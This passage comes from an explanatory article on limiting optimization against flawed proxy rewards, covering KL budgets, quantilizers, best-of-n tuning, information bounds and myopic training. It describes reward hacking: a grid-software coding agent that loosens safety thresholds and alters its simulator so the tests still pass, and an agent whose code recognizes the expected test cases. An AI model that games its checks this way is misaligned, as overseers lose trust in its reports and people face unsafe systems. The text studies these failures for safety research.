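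Developers could also use the average of the s lowest probabilities as a reference for a KL cap. It never exceeds the average of the safe models, so the argument for the pessimistic imitator also applies here, and computing it takes only k evaluations per answer. Kalai and colleagues do not test this use. They warn that even harmless models may overlap very little, in which case their method rarely returns an answer. This reference also gives no protection against faults that the models share, such as vulnerability to the same prompts that defeat safety training.

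Pessimism also limits the agent to what a person might do. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. Another reader doubted that imitation is fundamentally more limited than reward, since both have to extrapolate from past cases. Someone replied that people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this objection and aim for performance that is decently superhuman but not catastrophic.

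### Too few demonstrations

A reference policy can also be overconfident. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots whose reference policy was a neural network fitted to a small set of expert demonstrations. The network predicted a normal distribution over movements for each situation, but the variance shrank toward zero away from the demonstrations, where it should have been largest.

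When the robot's policy and the reference are both normal distributions, the KL divergence between them contains the term (μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²), where μ is the policy's mean and μ₀ and σ₀² are the reference's mean and variance. If the robot's average movement differs from the reference by 0.1, this term is 0.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 5 nats at 0.001. An overconfident reference therefore forces the robot to copy its predictions even in unfamiliar situations, where they are poor. In an experiment that changed only the reference variance, smaller variances produced larger penalties and unstable training.

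Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. On a door-opening task, they gave every reference the same predicted movements and varied only how it estimated uncertainty. Robots trained with the Gaussian process succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while those trained with neural network estimates succeeded at most 20% of the time. Neither averaging several networks nor setting a minimum variance solved the problem. On a running task, the Gaussian process worked as well with one demonstration as with fifteen.

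The remedy gives the robot more freedom where the reference policy is uncertain. This helped because the reward measured the intended outcome, such as whether the door opened. With a flawed proxy, unfamiliar situations are where the optimizer in Theorem 1 can exploit the proxy, whereas a pessimistic imitator would respond to the same uncertainty by asking for help.

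## How large the limit should be

Even with a sound reference policy, a developer has to choose a KL budget K, a coefficient β, a quantilizer's fraction q or a number of samples n. The proxy and the reference policy alone can't determine the best value. In the example with an ordinary, a good and a disastrous answer, the best KL budget for the tilted policy is 0.19 nats. If the rare answer were excellent instead of disastrous, the best budget would be unlimited. The proxy scores and reference probabilities are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only those quantities can give a good budget in both.

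*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers can't locate the turning point in advance, so they should stop optimizing early enough to leave a safety margin. But without knowing the turning point, they can't tell whether a margin is wide enough. Theory would help more if it tied the turning point to something developers can find out, such as how much information the proxy contains or how many comparisons were used to build it.

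### How much a safe proxy has to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment perfectly and picks the policy with the highest proxy reward. The proxy and true rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that the designer sets between two values. The higher one, the "contemporary value", is the best expected true reward of an agent that knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. Such an agent is useless but mostly harmless. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there. The lower one, the "primordial value", is the best expected true reward of an agent that knows the environment but optimizes an arbitrary goal. This agent is much worse because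 it may be competent enough to rearrange the world to suit that goal.

Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the true reward that a proxy needs if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold. In the simplest version, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, a fraction s of outcomes are safe, and the agent can reach any given outcome with probability p. For the agent to end in a safe outcome with probability v, the proxy must contain at least

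(1/p) · [ v·log₂(v/s) + (1 − v)·log₂( (1 − v)/(1 − s) ) ] bits

The factor 1/p appears because the designer writes the proxy without knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If the outcomes are sorted at random into 1/p groups and only one group turns out to be reachable, the agent will choose the top-scoring outcome in that group. The top scorer therefore has to be safe in most of the groups. The expression in square brackets is the information needed for one group, and these amounts add up across groups because the groups are independent.

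Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, the agent can reach any given outcome with a probability of one in a billion, and the designer wants a safe result half the time. The bracketed term is then 9.0 bits and the total is nine billion bits. A comparison between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least nine billion comparisons.

The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its proxy rewards it for fewer outages and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could patch either fault after noticing it but could not list every such fault beforehand. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a safe reward for this agent might take millions or billions of terabytes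 to specify. They seem to confuse the information needed to describe one exact outcome, which might be a terabyte, with the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which is only log₂(1/s) bits, where s is the fraction of outcomes that are safe. If one in a million is safe, that is 20 bits. The total could still be enormous if s is much smaller than one in a billion.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one blackout is bad would then give no information about any other blackout, whereas reward models are useful only because they generalize. A second theorem partly relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent between cells. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the probability that the agent can reach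 the cell.

Marklund and colleagues argue that p would remain tiny, but they assume that the agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none. A broad cell such as "the power stays on" would nearly always contain at least one reachable outcome. With p close to 1, the requirement in the example falls from nine billion bits to nine bits. The theorem is therefore alarming only if what people want depends on a huge number of unrelated details. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalization to later work.

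They have since revised the definition of catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare an agent with a "baseline value", what would happen if nobody deployed it, and an "orthogonal value", what a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences would be worth. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value)

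A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline. In the paper's small gridworld, where people have already moved the state close to what they want, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that lowers the value to 3.9 has undone half of the benefit, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic. A developer can use this measure to state how much loss a limit must prevent, but not to find the limit that would prevent it.

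### Goldilocks' Law

The earlier paper also proves that a weaker agent can benefit from a proxy that would lead a fully capable one to catastrophe. The weaker agent follows the tilted policy, with a reference policy that chooses uniformly among the best uninformed policies. Marklund and colleagues prove that however few bits the proxy may contain, some proxy within that allowance and some positive α give an expected true reward above the contemporary value. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

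The proof constructs a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus independent normal noise, with η small enough to meet the information limit. (This η is unrelated to the degree of catastrophe.) As α increases from 0, the true reward initially rises at a rate of η times its average variance across the reference policies. That rate is positive, so a small enough positive α increases the true reward.

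The proof doesn't show how small α has to be, how much the agent gains or where the gain disappears. It also concerns a proxy constructed for the proof. If a developer's actual proxy is negatively correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, optimizing it would reduce the true reward from the first step.

In a simple example with the same kind of noise, the best α depends on how far the proxy scores the harmless outcome above the average harmful one. Suppose the reference policy leads to one harmless outcome 90% of the time and otherwise to one of a billion equally likely harmful outcomes. The proxy scores the harmless outcome d, and the harmful outcomes' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Tilting multiplies the odds of harm by exp(α²/2 − αd). The odds are lowest at α = d and return to their starting value at α = 2d. After that they climb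 steeply, because a few of the billion harmful outcomes have very high scores by chance.

| α | Probability of harm, d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 8.9% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 23% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 69% | 33% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 98% | 86% | 10% |

Setting α to 2 is ideal if d = 2, achieves nothing if d = 1 and more than doubles the harm if d = 0.5. A developer can measure d only by finding out which outcomes are harmless.

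### A budget that grows with the data

Aouad and colleagues relate the budget to the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, M, which every developer knows. They find that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer collects M comparisons between pairs of responses, and the policy then picks a relevant response within a KL budget of K. Whatever the policy does, its expected gain over a reference policy that ignores rewards is at most

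σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The K term is the usual √K ceiling. The data term comes from the number of relevant responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than the best of about 2pM normal draws, and the best of N such draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

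Extra budget stops being useful once K reaches about ln(pM). Multiplying M by 100 therefore justifies raising the budget by ln 100, or 4.6 nats. For best-of-n sampling, that means about 100 times as many samples. If M is 300,000 comparisons and one response in a thousand is relevant, the data term is 6.4 nats and the gain is at most 3.6σ. With 30 million comparisons, the data term is 11.0 nats and the gain is at most 4.7σ, so 100 times as much data raises the maximum gain by less than a third.

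The formula is less exact as a guide to setting the limit. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same form, but with ln(p√(2M)) as the data term. If every response is relevant and M is 300,000, this term is 6.7 nats, while the original formula's is 13.3. For best-of-n, these values correspond to about 2,100 and 1.6 million samples.

In the theorem's construction, the proxy is the average true reward given the data. Its errors cancel out on average, so a policy that raises the proxy raises the true reward equally. Beyond ln(pM), the true reward levels off instead of falling, so the theorem also doesn't show that a larger budget does harm. The warning about overoptimization has to be based on reward models that fall short of this ideal.

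They tested the data term with Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, as the gold model. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they then applied best-of-n and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. For the smallest proxy, the fits were:

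| Gain grows in proportion to | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The √(log M) curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation for all three proxies when the labels had no noise. Exponential tilting of the same responses gave similar results. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, the curve explained about 95% to 96% of the variation.

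These results are strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly. They hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M for the smallest proxy, although √(log M) fits better for the two larger ones when labels have no noise. More importantly, the fits describe the height of the peak, not its location. Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to find the best n for each proxy, so the experiment does not test whether a developer who set K to ln(pM) would have stopped at the peak.

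The assumption that rewards are normally distributed is another weakness. Gold scores were skewed toward low values for all four prompts examined, and the scaling law still held. But a model with independent normal rewards leaves out answers that are rare, disastrous and consistently overrated. In the three-answer example, if the people making the comparisons shared the proxy's error, more comparisons would not raise the best budget above 0.19 nats, but the budget given by a formula based on log M would keep rising.

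### Setting q from measured error

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on k, the average amount by which the proxy overrates the reference policy's actions. A designer who can estimate k can choose q by maximizing the guaranteed true reward, E_Q[U] − k/q. If proxy scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best choices are:

| Average overrating k | Best q | KL (nats) | Guaranteed true reward |
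|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 50% | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.047 | 10% | 2.3 | 1.28 |
| 0.0034 | 1% | 4.6 | 2.33 |
| 0.00028 | 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.09 |

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) develops this idea for an agent that is uncertain about the true reward. The agent learns a probability distribution over the value of each policy from human-scored examples. The designer tests this distribution on scored examples held back from training and calculates an upper bound on its average error under ordinary behaviour. Dividing that bound by q gives an upper bound on the error under the quantilizer. The agent then considers every true reward consistent with this second bound and chooses the distribution over policies with the highest worst-case value.

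Gillen's measure of error also counts how confident the agent was, so the solution is not always a quantilizer. An ordinary quantilizer always includes the highest-scoring policies, but this solution is more selective and sometimes drops them because their estimates are too uncertain.

A loose error bound weakens the guarantee. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of 16% for an image classifier whose actual error was about 1.8%. If k were really 0.0034 and a designer overestimated it by the same factor, the best q would rise from 1% to about 7% and the guarantee would fall from 2.33 to 1.49. Held-out examples give tighter estimates but can miss rare errors.

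### Tuning best-of-n

When selecting among finished answers, a developer can search for the turning point directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* introduces an algorithm for this called HedgeTune. It takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores and replaces each proxy score with its rank u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n selects rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the developer can calculate the average true reward for every n from the same scored answers. HedgeTune finds the n at which this average stops rising.

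Suppose the true reward equals the rank, except that the top 1% of answers are worthless. The best n is then about 10, with a true reward of 0.81. At n = 100 the true reward is 0.36, below the 0.49 from a single draw. If only the top 0.1% are worthless, the best n is about 31. In general, the best n is roughly one over the square root of the worthless fraction. A developer has to score enough answers to find that fraction.

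The paper also tunes soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At the best λ, the proxy and true reward have zero covariance among the selected answers, as they do at the tilted policy's turning point. Another variant draws a Poisson-distributed number of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. For evenly spread scores, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the tilted policy's at the same proxy reward, so a developer can try different strengths of optimization without retraining the model.

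In a test where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 answers, soft best-of-n with the best λ got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onward. With reward models trained on noisy labels, tuning λ also reached the peak of the true-reward curve. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was no optimization. Tuning λ requires true scores for a one-time calibration, which the paper suggests getting from a language model judge or a more expensive reward model. Any errors in those scores carry over to the calibration.

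A single setting may also have to serve several aims. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-n with 75 candidate actions on models that control robots from camera images and instructions. No single temperature was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error. The paper calls the improvement modest.

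### Which answers to label

Since all of these methods depend on true scores, it matters which answers receive them. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use a small number of expert labels to correct the proxy before training. They prove that the trained policy's shortfall, measured as lost free energy under the true reward, is at most

(α/2) · C · Var(remaining error)

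The variance is over the distribution that the labelled answers came from. C is the largest factor by which any policy that training might produce could raise an answer's probability relative to that distribution. More optimization therefore requires either a more accurate proxy or labels that better cover the answers the new policy will give.

Labelling answers sampled from the reference policy is an inefficient way to find the bad answers that the proxy overrates. Suppose a model has one good answer and a hundred overrated bad ones, and the reference policy gives any of the bad ones only once in a thousand times. Correcting an answer's score requires labelling that answer. By their theorem, even after 71,000 labels on the reference policy's answers, a strongly optimized policy would, with 95% probability, still give bad answers at least a tenth of the time. About 1,500 labels are enough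 to find all hundred bad answers with 95% probability if the labelled answers come from their "envelope" distribution, which starts from the policy that training against the uncorrected proxy would produce and gives extra weight to its rarer answers.

In experiments on clinical notes and a controlled flattery task, correcting the proxy with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with samples from the original model did not. The method assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the proxy, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say a developer usually can't verify. It also requires optimizing against the faulty proxy first, which is reasonable for drafts of clinical notes but dangerous if the agent acts in the world while it learns.

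### The cost in performance

A limit strict enough to prevent the worst errors also prevents improvements where the proxy is accurate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, argues for this reason that limiting optimization uniformly would reduce performance too much. Gillen concedes that such a capability limit will be tempting to bypass, and Marklund and colleagues describe reducing risk without losing capability as an open problem.

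The loss from using one cap for every prompt depends on how much the proxy's quality varies between prompts. Suppose the proxy is reliable on half of all prompts, where the true gain from K nats of divergence is √K. On the other half, the gain is 2√K − K, which peaks at 1 nat and falls to zero at 4 nats. The best single cap is 2.25 nats, with an average gain of 1.13. A cap of 9 nats on the reliable prompts and 1 nat on the others would raise the average gain to 2.0. To set these caps, the developer has to know which prompts are reliable, because under a cap on only the average divergence, the optimizer would put the divergence wherever the proxy rises fastest.

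One reply to the objection is therefore to restrict only the kind of optimization that is hardest to check. The DeepMind plan considers training for robustness and myopic training, though both have drawbacks too. *MONA* (2025) is a myopic method for agents that work in many steps. It trains the agent to maximize only the immediate reward for each step, which includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The agent then gains nothing from setting up an exploit that raises its reward several steps later, even if the overseer would never have noticed it. It can still optimize as hard as before within each step.

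This leaves exploits that need only one step. In the paper's programming task, the agent can write code that recognizes the expected test cases and returns the right output for each. *MONA* argues that such exploits are usually easier to detect and advises designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately. The designer still has to choose a limit, but it now applies to the length of a step, and people can test how accurately they evaluate steps of different lengths before training begins.

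Marklund and colleagues suggest another way to avoid a permanent limit, by continually updating the proxy while the agent works. The designer can react to what the agent does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Their information bound applies to a reward fixed in advance for every situation the agent might meet. With updates, the designer needs to supply information only about the situations that arise, provided the agent asks before doing anything irreversible.
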